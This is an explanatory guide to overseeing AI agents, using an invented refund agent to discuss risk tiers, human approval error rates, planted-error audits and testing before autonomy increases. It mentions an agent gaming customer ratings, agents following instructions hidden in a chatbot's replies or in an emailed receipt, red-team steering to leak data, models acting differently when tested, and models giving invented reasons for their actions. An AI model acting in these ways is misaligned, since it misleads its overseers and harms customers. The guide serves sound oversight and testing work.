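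Tiers can also determine how much scrutiny a proposal gets before launch. The drug company MSD gives agents with little agency a quick review, requires an impact assessment for those in the middle, and refers those with the most agency to its technical architects, with tests where appropriate. IMDA adds that MSD by default confines agents in purchased software to the vendor's own system. The vendor has tested its agent there, but may never have tested it working in other companies' software.

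The Singapore bank OCBC instead kept all decisions with people and gave its agents only narrow tasks, because errors in their work could matter a great deal. At OCBC's private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, agents read customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. The agents run only when a predefined workflow starts them. IMDA reports that people review the work at critical points and approve the final memo.

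### The security agencies' line

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its five partner agencies are stricter. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies are writing with the growing use of agents in critical infrastructure and defence in mind, though they also address industry in general.

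They sort the security risks of agents into five groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Group of risks | How it could affect the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent can open the whole customer database when it needs one order |
| Design and configuration | A payment key from the trial period still works after launch |
| Behavioural | The agent finds that approving doubtful requests earns better customer ratings |
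| Structural | A second agent treats every refund as proof of a faulty product and offers a voucher |
| Accountability | The log doesn't show whether a person or an agent raised the cap |

A payment cap limits the damage from several of these but doesn't remove any of them. It doesn't address the exposed customer records or stop the second agent from handing out vouchers. A deployer that firmly limits payments may still have dealt with only one of the ways its agent can cause harm.

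The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners also recommend increasing autonomy in steps, but only within low-risk work. Like the bank supervisor, they want organisations to manage agents through existing security arrangements.

How strict the line is depends on what "low-risk" means. If a task can count as low-risk because it has good controls, the agencies and IMDA hardly disagree, since both would let a well-controlled agent pay refunds. If the task has to be low-risk without controls, the line probably excludes payments. The words "non-sensitive" and the warning about critical systems favour the stricter reading, because controls don't make customer data less sensitive.

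On that reading, OCBC's agents would fail the test because they read some of the most private documents a bank holds, even though they make no decisions. Even Stage 1 of the refund agent might fail, since it needs customers' names and orders to draft a decision.

### Better controls or a fixed line?

The case for letting an agent's autonomy rise with controls starts with the fact that task type is a crude measure of risk. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund are the same type of task. Forbidding all refunds avoids the danger of large ones but gives up the savings from automating small ones. A cap on the refund amount would let the agent issue small refunds while blocking large ones.

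Leaving the work to people has risks too. Suppose the retailer's staff wrongly pay 2% of small refunds and the agent wrongly pays 1%. Using staff instead of the agent would then raise the cost of bad refunds from $720 to $1,440 a day, and the retailer would also have to pay wages. The OCC expects well-controlled agents to serve customers faster, detect more fraud and widen access to financial services, and a bank that keeps the work manual misses those benefits.

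A rule based on controls also gives a deployer a way to revise an agent's limits as evidence about its safeguards comes in. Dayos keeps its agent away from Tier 3 for now but intends to reconsider particular actions as safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection are shown to work. A ban on a whole type of task would have to be rewritten before such evidence could make a difference.

However, a risk rating is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and those often come from people who want the project to go ahead. A team can more easily convince itself that a new alarm lowers a risk from high to medium than that medical records are non-sensitive.

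Controls can also fail together. If a cap, an alarm and a daily audit each catch nine attacks in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three, provided that their failures are independent. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to raise the cap, silence the alarm and edit the log within a few minutes.

Who bears the loss also matters. If the refund agent overpays, the retailer loses money that it chose to put at risk, but if an agent shuts down part of a power grid, people who never agreed to the risk lose their electricity, and the operator's savings on staff can't make up for that. Security agencies have to consider power grids as well as retailers, so they have good reason to prefer a rule that works even for organisations with poor judgement.

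In practice, the two sides overlap. IMDA's framework relies on controls, but IMDA also advises against some types of task when an agent's controls are immature. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, launched with limited security controls, and IMDA advises against using it as supplied in any critical system, including those that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

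The best approach to a task depends largely on whether the deployer can cap the worst outcome without relying on the model. The retailer can do this through its payment system. If the system allows at most 2,250 refunds a day of at most $100 each, the agent can't pay out more than $225,000 in a day, however badly it behaves. That loss would be painful, but the retailer can calculate it in advance and decide whether it could survive it. The potential harm from an agent with control over a power grid or an unrestricted copy of a customer database has no such limit, so the agencies' approach makes more sense there.

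The refund agent also puts customer data at risk. The retailer can limit the agent to one order at a time, which keeps a single mistake small, but it can't estimate the cost of a leak as precisely as that of a payment. It should therefore restrict access to data separately, even if the payment cap is low.

### Rating Stages 3 and 4

The nine factors also work for the retailer's agent, even though the retailer isn't a bank. The ratings below are judgements about an invented case. "High" always means high risk, so an irreversible action gets a high rating for reversibility.

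| Factor | Stage 3: pays up to $100 alone | Stage 4: pays up to $500 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision consequence | Low: at most $100 per mistake | Medium: at most $500 |
| Reversibility | High: the retailer can't reverse a payment | High |
| Customer and financial impact | Medium: about $72,000 a day leaves without approval | High: up to $172,000 |
| Autonomy | High: nobody approves refunds below the cap | High |
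| Data sensitivity | Medium: names, addresses, payment details | Medium |
| Explainability | Medium: staff can check the records, but the agent may invent its reasons | Medium |
| Provenance | Medium: a vendor's agent on another company's model | Medium |
| Permission scope | Low: one order, up to $100 | Medium: one order, up to $500 |
| Interdependencies | Medium: order records, payment system, goodwill agent | Medium |

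Six of the nine ratings stay the same, and the three that rise all do so because of the higher cap.

The retailer now has to turn nine ratings into one tier. If it uses the worst rating, both stages are high-risk, because a $40 payment is as irreversible as a $400 one. If it scores low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 and takes the average, Stage 3 scores 2.0 and Stage 4 scores 2.3, so both are medium. Either way, the two stages are in the same tier, just as they share a level on the autonomy scales. The retailer should therefore treat the new cap as a material change and review the agent again, even though its tier stays the same.

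Customer and financial impact determines the result. The retailer tolerates an average of $900 a day in wrong payments, and Stage 3 averages $720. Suppose all 200 larger requests fall below the $500 cap and average $250, or $50,000 a day in total. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of them as well, it would lose another $500 a day, for a total of $1,220. Stage 4 would therefore exceed the limit that Stage 3 meets, even though the agent and its error rate are the same.

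Only $180 of the daily tolerance is left, so to pass, the agent could wrongly pay at most 0.36% of the larger refunds, which is less than one mistake a day. These requests are also the most attractive to fraudsters.

The retailer could instead make larger refunds easier to reverse. If the payment system held each one for a day, staff could cancel a wrong refund before it was sent, and the reversibility rating would improve. Checks during the hold would need to catch at least 64% of the wrong payments to bring the total down to $900. Automatic checks might manage that, for example by comparing the claim with the warehouse scan and the customer's earlier refunds. But if staff have to examine all 200 refunds to reach 64%, the retailer is back at Stage 3, and customers wait an extra day for their money.

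## How well does human approval catch an agent's errors?

At Stage 2 of the invented retailer's plan, an employee approves or rejects every refund before the agent pays it. In an earlier example, the agent wrongly proposed 54 small refunds a day and staff caught 36 of them, or about 67%. That rate may be optimistic, because in four experiments from 2026, people caught between 14% and 60% of the errors and unwanted actions that an agent showed them.

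Part of the explanation is automation bias, the over-reliance that NIST warns about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias also leads people to discount information that contradicts the automated output. Another part is reflexive approval, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, calls it approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Automation bias can affect the first refund of the morning, while approval fatigue builds up over the day, so shorter shifts would help only with approval fatigue.

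*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the problem to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. At the retailer, staff who have only clicked "approve" for a year may no longer be good at judging refunds, yet they would have to process refunds by hand if the agent broke down.

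*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Error-detection rates in experiments

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest of the four experiments. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request in which researchers had substituted a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading bank transactions.

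The other two experiments tested how well people judge an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent whose code sometimes had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered research questions correctly.

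| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | Once in a session | 143 of 1,053 (14%) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | One task in three | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer | Half of the answers | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Yan | An action beyond the task | 7 of 18 actions | 142 of 238 (60%) |

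The figure of 13 in 24 follows from the accuracy and confidence scores that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The Yan figure covers only the people who approved every action individually.

The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking, but the lowest detection rate comes from the study in which errors were rarest. People miss more of what they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students did no better, because a vote helps only if most individual judgements are right. Only 3% of the refund agent's small proposals are wrong, so its reviewers would see errors even less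 often than the students did.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, old and new. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

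Knowledge of the work seems to help. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed, but practice may explain some of the increase.

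A visible failure made people more careful, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, but they suggest the retailer shouldn't expect one mistake to keep its staff alert for a month.

Real employees might do better than the participants, who had little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Anthropic also had an interest in its result, because it was explaining why it would replace manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But even if people caught three times as many of the commands as Anthropic measured,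 they would still miss most of them.

To stay within the retailer's $900 daily tolerance, staff must catch at least 32 of the 54 wrong refunds, or 59%. If they caught 39%, about 33 wrong refunds would go out each day, costing roughly $1,300. At 14%, the cost would be almost $1,900. The 39% and 14% rates come from other kinds of work, so they aren't forecasts, but they show that human approval alone doesn't guarantee an acceptable loss.

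### What users do as they gain experience

Experiments last about an hour, so the best evidence for longer periods is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses records of how people work with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight changes form with experience but doesn't disappear.

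That is plausible, but interruptions don't measure how many errors people catch. In 32% of interruptions, the most common kind, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than others from the start. The data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

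Later figures from Anthropic are less reassuring, with users approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses permissions. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is to be expected, but the figures give little evidence of users refusing requests.

Approvals also fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do, and some cases involved both. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, but they do show that people switch off approval prompts when they get hundreds of them.

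A deployer should decide who can change the approval setting. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. If a company's current stage requires human approval, an update like this could change the form of oversight without a gate review by the company. Administrators can enforce a different setting across their organisation, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

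### Why approving everything can be worse

Each request for approval uses some of the reviewer's attention, even when the action is harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. An automatic filter scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

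In Turan's analysis, a filter decides which of an agent's actions go to a human reviewer. When the filter sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. Sending even fewer let more through again, because the filter itself missed too many dangerous actions. The analysis assumes that reviewers tire as requests increase, so it explains how more approvals could reduce safety but doesn't measure the effect in people. Some evidence of that effect comes from Anthropic's testers, who blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

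People seem to check an agent's work more carefully when it asks for approval at an important moment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, participants almost always examined the agent's work when it asked for confirmation before a step such as placing an order. At other times they tended to accept its choices. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of that gap may come from users rejecting safe plans that they dislike.

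Reducing the number of requests isn't enough, however. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the result still suggests that having less to read doesn't by itself make people read carefully.

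Which actions need approval and what each request contains also matter. IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes actions, and unusual ones, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. It wants requests to be short and make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. In one of its cases, a coding assistant from the technology company Tencent explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. A request from the refund agent could show the original order records, the customer's earlier refunds, and a warning if the warehouse scan is missing.

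*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a whole plan at once, much like NIST's "flight plan", as one way to reduce fatigue. This suits a long task such as arranging an exchange, but it does little for the retailer's small refunds, because each one is a separate decision about a different customer.

### The time it takes to check 1,800 refunds

Payments are irreversible, so under IMDA's advice a person would approve all 1,800 small refunds a day. The table shows what this would require if each reviewer checks refunds for six hours a day and costs $25 an hour, an invented figure.

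| Time per refund | Hours a day | Reviewers | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 4 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 5 | $750 |
| 4 minutes | 120 | 20 | $3,000 |

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants took nearly four minutes to judge an answer, but a refund is simpler to check than web research, so a minute might be enough to open the order and compare it with the policy.

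One employee spending eight seconds on each small refund could approve them all in a morning, and the retailer could truthfully report that a person had approved every one. At four minutes each, the checks would cost more than the errors, since all 54 wrong refunds total only $2,160. A one-minute check pays for itself if it stops at least 19 of them. This comparison counts only the retailer's money. A reviewer who notices that the agent has refused a valid request also helps the customer.

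The retailer may accept a loss on checking for a while because it also uses Stage 2 to learn how good the agent is. It could learn this more cheaply by giving the agent fewer refunds. If the agent handled only 450 small refunds a day and staff decided the rest as before, five reviewers could spend four minutes on each of the agent's proposals.

Even a reviewer who spends a minute on each refund will handle more than 50 requests in the first hour. Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after their first 50. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate reviewers and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. The retailer could switch its staff between approvals and other customer work every hour, which would also give them practice in deciding refunds themselves.

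### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly and suggests two indicators. One is the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that people reject or change. A low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. The other is response time, because very quick decisions may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If nine employees each reject 3% of refunds and the tenth employee rejects almost none, the retailer should find out why. This comparison won't reveal a problem if all ten have stopped reading the requests.

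A low override rate can mean that the agent makes few errors or that reviewers miss many of them. If staff correctly reject 18 of the 1,800 small refunds each day, the override rate is 1% whether the agent made only those 18 errors or made many more that staff approved.

| | Good agent, careful staff | Poor agent, careless staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed each day | 20 | 90 |
| Rejected by staff | 18 | 18 |
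| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 2 ($80) | 72 ($2,880) |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | About 90 | About 20 |

Only the last row lets the retailer tell the two apart, because in real operation nobody knows how many wrong refunds the agent proposed. A planted error is a case that the deployer deliberately makes wrong and mixes in with the real ones. Since the retailer knows how many it planted, it can calculate the share that staff caught. That share also helps correct estimates of the agent's error rate for mistakes that nobody noticed.

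A falling override rate may mean that the agent is making fewer errors or that staff are reviewing its requests less carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit more than growing trust. A team that wants to move to Stage 3 could present six months of approvals as proof that the agent is reliable, even though staff may have been too busy to check its work.

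The retailer has to make sure that approving a planted error never leads to a payment. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The retailer's payment system could likewise recognise and discard planted cases. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

The planted errors should vary in difficulty. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used eight planted defects in a data analysis, five of them visible in the text and three that people could find only by checking a claim against the evidence. For refunds, an easy error would be a request that arrives 40 days after delivery when the limit is 30. A hard one would be an agent's summary that cites a nonexistent warehouse scan. The retailer should report the catch rates for easy and hard errors separately, because a test with only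 easy errors would overstate how well reviewers perform. It should also count how many valid refunds staff reject, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every request.

The number of planted errors matters because of the prevalence effect. Ten a day would raise the share of wrong proposals from 3% to about 3.5%, which staff are unlikely to notice. Two hundred a day would raise it to almost 13%, and the retailer would then be measuring staff who were used to finding errors.

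That effect is useful for training. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had people label images of blood cells on a medical crowdsourcing platform, with immediate feedback on some of the images. When half of the feedback images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, a fifth of which were cancerous in both cases. Such training would probably also cause more false alarms, which at the retailer means refusing honest customers. The retailer could hold short training sessions full of errors, with feedback after each case, and keep the planted errors rare in daily work.

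*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The test measures the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and people miss. According to the paper, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. The retailer could adopt the same measure once it adds automatic checks, because people don't need to catch flaws that the software stops.

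Response time is a rough signal of how carefully a reviewer checked. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But a reviewer may have left the desk with a case open, and some refunds are obvious. The signal works best at the extreme, since someone who approves a refund in three seconds can't have read the order. Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may also help. Participants rated their thoroughness 4.1 out of 5 when they caught a defect and 3.5 when they missed one, whereas their confidence was high either way.

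Planted errors test only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the retailer can have a second employee decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. At four minutes per case, reviewing 50 cases a day takes a little over three hours. If 3% of the agent's proposals are wrong, each day's sample would include only one or two of them, so the results build up slowly.

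Hiding the agent's answer is meant to prevent it from influencing the second reviewer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimate from a tissue image before they saw advice from an AI system. After seeing the advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in only 38 of 560 cases (7%). That fits the case for judging first, but it doesn't show how the experts would have done if they had seen the advice at the start. They also used the advice to correct a wrong judgement in 29 cases, so the retailer should compare the agent's answer with the blind decision afterwards and have someone investigate each disagreement. The two may agree and both be wrong, particularly with a rare kind of fraud that neither the agent nor the employee has learned to recognise.

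## What evidence should an agent produce before it gets more autonomy?

The hypothetical retailer wants to move its refund agent from Stage 2, where staff approve every payment, to Stage 3, where the agent can pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. Before the move, the retailer can gather seven kinds of evidence: the supplier's documents, tests on its own cases, repeated runs of the same case, simulated attacks, shadow mode, a supervised pilot and a limited release. The early kinds cost little and put no money at risk, but they come from conditions least like those in Stage 3.

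### Deciding what to find out

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for planning tests of AI systems, including agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. An organisation that follows the method builds an assessment around its own objectives. The assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and each Block relates to something the organisation wants to measure.

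*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the method's four stages. The right-hand column applies them to the invented refund agent.

| TEVV-Athlon stage | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Ask whether wrong payments would stay within $900 a day if nobody approved small refunds |
| Define and construct | Choose Blocks, such as accuracy under the returns policy and resistance to fraud, and design Events to measure them |
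| Apply and measure | Run the Events and record the results |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Work out which conclusions the results support, what they assume and what nobody tested |

The draft doesn't list tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this because companies can become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. But letting teams choose their own tests has the same weakness as letting them set their own risk tolerance, because a team can get a reassuring result by choosing an easy test. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide what the agent is tested for.

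NIST also warns about Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose the retailer gives its vendor 500 test cases, and the vendor adjusts the agent until it gets 99% of them right. The agent may be no better on any other cases. The retailer can reduce this problem by keeping half the cases secret until the final test.

### What a supplier can establish

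A vendor can document which model its agent uses, how it tested the agent and where the agent tends to fail. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that this isn't enough, because the vendor can establish what the product is capable of, but the deployer's configuration determines what the installed agent can reach and do. An agent with read-only access in a test environment carries a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A vendor's 98% success rate at other shops doesn't reflect the retailer's unusual returns policy or the old payment key the retailer left active.

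Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and his co-authors propose that banks write a claim about each deployed agent that tests could disprove. The claim specifies the agent's autonomy, the conditions it works in, the actions it may take and the controls that contain it. Each part can fail in its own way:

- **Autonomy:** the approval logs show that people accept requests by reflex.
- **Conditions:** the agent carries on with a case outside its scope.
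- **Actions:** its permissions allow something that the claim excludes.
- **Controls:** a control appears in the documents but not in the running system.

If the agent misses a minimum safety requirement, the claim fails even if its average performance is high.

The proposal grades the evidence behind a claim at three levels. A claim is "asserted" when the institution compiles its existing evidence, "validated" when it tests the agent in its own environment, and "verified" when a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. If the retailer relied on the vendor's documents alone, its claim would only be "asserted". The proposal is a working draft from September 2026 with no track record yet, and its details are specific to finance. But a retailer can still borrow the idea of making claims that could turn out to be false.

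### Tests on the retailer's own cases

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows the organisation's procedures, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors and unusual cases. Correct tool use includes choosing the right tools, giving them the right inputs and calling them in the right order.

The retailer could run the agent on 500 past requests in a copy of its order and payment systems. Two employees should first decide each case again from scratch, because scoring the agent against the original decisions would count the staff's old mistakes as correct answers. The copy should sometimes respond slowly or return an error, as the real systems do. IMDA wants test environments to resemble live ones but warns against too early giving an agent tools that affect the real world.

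Past cases show how the agent handles familiar requests, but not how it would deal with a product the shop has never sold. They are also a poor test of conversation, because the customer in an old record can't answer a new question. Simulated customers help with this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, 98 of them in retail, in which a simulated customer reveals some facts only if the agent asks.

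### Why the final answer isn't enough

In four invented runs of the same $40 refund request, the agent ends with the same message: "Your refund is on its way."

| What the agent did | Payment records | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the order and the warehouse scan, then paid $40 | Right | Right |
| Paid $40, got no confirmation, and paid again | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refunded a different order by the same customer | Wrong | Wrong |
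| Paid $40 without looking for a scan, though the item had in fact arrived | Right | Wrong |

Anyone who graded only the message would pass all four. Li and colleagues instead grade the records, using software to check that the agent made every required change and no others. A run fails if any check fails. Many of the failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, so neither the agent's reply nor the absence of error messages was a good sign of success.

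A check of the records would still pass the run in which the agent never looked for a scan, but that agent will eventually pay for a parcel that hasn't arrived. IMDA therefore recommends testing the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. It suggests using fixed rules to check tool calls and having people or other models judge free-form reasoning. For the refund agent, a simple program could search the log for any payment without an earlier scan lookup.

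The steps can also explain a failure. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested computer-operating agents on tasks that included helping citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it received as required. IMDA reports that such findings can lead to more specific instructions for the agent. However, a model can generate false reasons for its actions, so the log of those actions is stronger evidence than its explanation.

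### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so a single success may be luck. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their tasks. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

| Model | Average success in a single run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Average success on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
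| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are only nine points apart on a single run, but if a task counts only when the model solves it on every attempt, Claude Opus 5 solved almost three times as many. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. That is useful to someone who can retry and keep the best result, but a shop can't take back a wrong payment and try again.

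Claude Opus 5's results also imply that it is highly dependable on some tasks and poor on others. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 3,500, but it did so on nearly half. The retailer could therefore sort its test cases into types, such as unopened items, damaged items and missing parcels, and run each case 20 times. At Stage 3, the agent would make payments without approval only for the types it handles consistently, and staff would keep approving the rest.

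The size of this gap varies widely across other tests. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% all ten times. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the leading models' rate of five successes in a row was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average, while the smaller gpt-5.4-mini's was 26.3 points below. A deployer therefore can't estimate an agent's consistency by taking a standard amount off a published score, and has to test the agent repeatedly on its own tasks.

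An agent's average score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared agents' recorded benchmark scores with new runs of the same tasks. Some tasks went better the second time and others worse, so the average hardly changed. One Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but it passed only 12 of them every time.

A model with a lower average can be more consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine. A retailer choosing between vendors should ask for both figures.

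IMDA also recommends varying the input slightly, because customers word the same request differently. The retailer could rephrase each message or list the items in a different order. Even a perfect record over 20 runs is weak evidence about faults that occur once in a thousand cases, and the number of cases a gate needs has to be worked out statistically.

### Simulated attacks

Li and colleagues' simulated customers cooperate with the agent, but some real customers won't, so the retailer also needs testers who try to make the agent pay money it shouldn't or reveal data it should protect.

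Good test attacks are designed around the agent's particular job. In the Singapore tests of computer-using agents, one agent's job was to test other companies' chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that hid harmful instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes followed the instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. For the refund agent, the equivalent is an emailed receipt with instructions hidden in it.

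The property company City Developments Limited had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its internal agent would leak data between users. The tests covered seven accounts and four business areas, according to IMDA. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also showed the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the gaps. The retailer's testers could use the same methods, posing as one customer to try to learn about another's order.

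The retailer can look for attacks it hasn't thought of in NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, which has a separate index of attacks on agents. A successful attack reveals a weakness the retailer can fix or contain. If every attack fails, the retailer knows only that those attempts didn't work. A fraudster with more time may find another way, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

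### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent decides how to handle live requests but doesn't carry anything out. Staff don't see its proposals, so it can't influence their decisions as it can at Stage 1. Two weeks of small refunds would give the retailer about 25,000 cases, including some about new products and whatever else customers ask about during that time.

The retailer then compares the agent's decisions with those of its staff. If they disagree on 4% of the 1,800 small refunds each day, someone has to settle 72 cases, which takes almost five hours at four minutes each. Some of the disagreements will be staff errors. Someone also needs to check a sample of the cases where they agree, since both can be wrong.

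An agent in shadow mode can't ask the customer anything and sees only the answers to the employee's questions. If it would have asked for a photograph and the employee didn't, the retailer can't find out what it would have done next. The agent's decisions also don't change any records, so the retailer won't see faults that appear only after a payment, such as paying again when the confirmation is late.

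### The supervised pilot

Stage 2 is a supervised pilot. The agent talks to customers and uses the real payment system, so the retailer can now see whether it asks sensible questions, how customers respond and how long approvals take. For the gate, the retailer should count every wrong refund the agent proposed, including those that staff stopped.

Supervision can remove the cases a deployer needs to learn from. Stability Solutions, a company that builds systems for recording and verifying data, has an agent that answers outsiders' questions about its products. Employees filter out attacks before the agent receives the messages. According to IMDA, the company expects this check to become unnecessary as the agent gets safer and more reliable. But an agent that never receives an attack can't show that it would resist one. The company could run the blocked messages through a copy of the agent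 in shadow mode and see how it responds.

The refund agent has a similar problem, since fraudsters have little reason to try it while a person approves each payment.

### Limited release

The retailer can learn how the agent and its customers behave without payment approval only by letting the agent pay some refunds that way, but it can keep this release small. If the agent pays a tenth of the small refunds without approval, that is 180 a day, worth about $7,200 on average and at most $18,000 under the $100 cap. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss is $72 a day. Because the limited release changes the agent's autonomy, it is a separate stage and needs its own approval.

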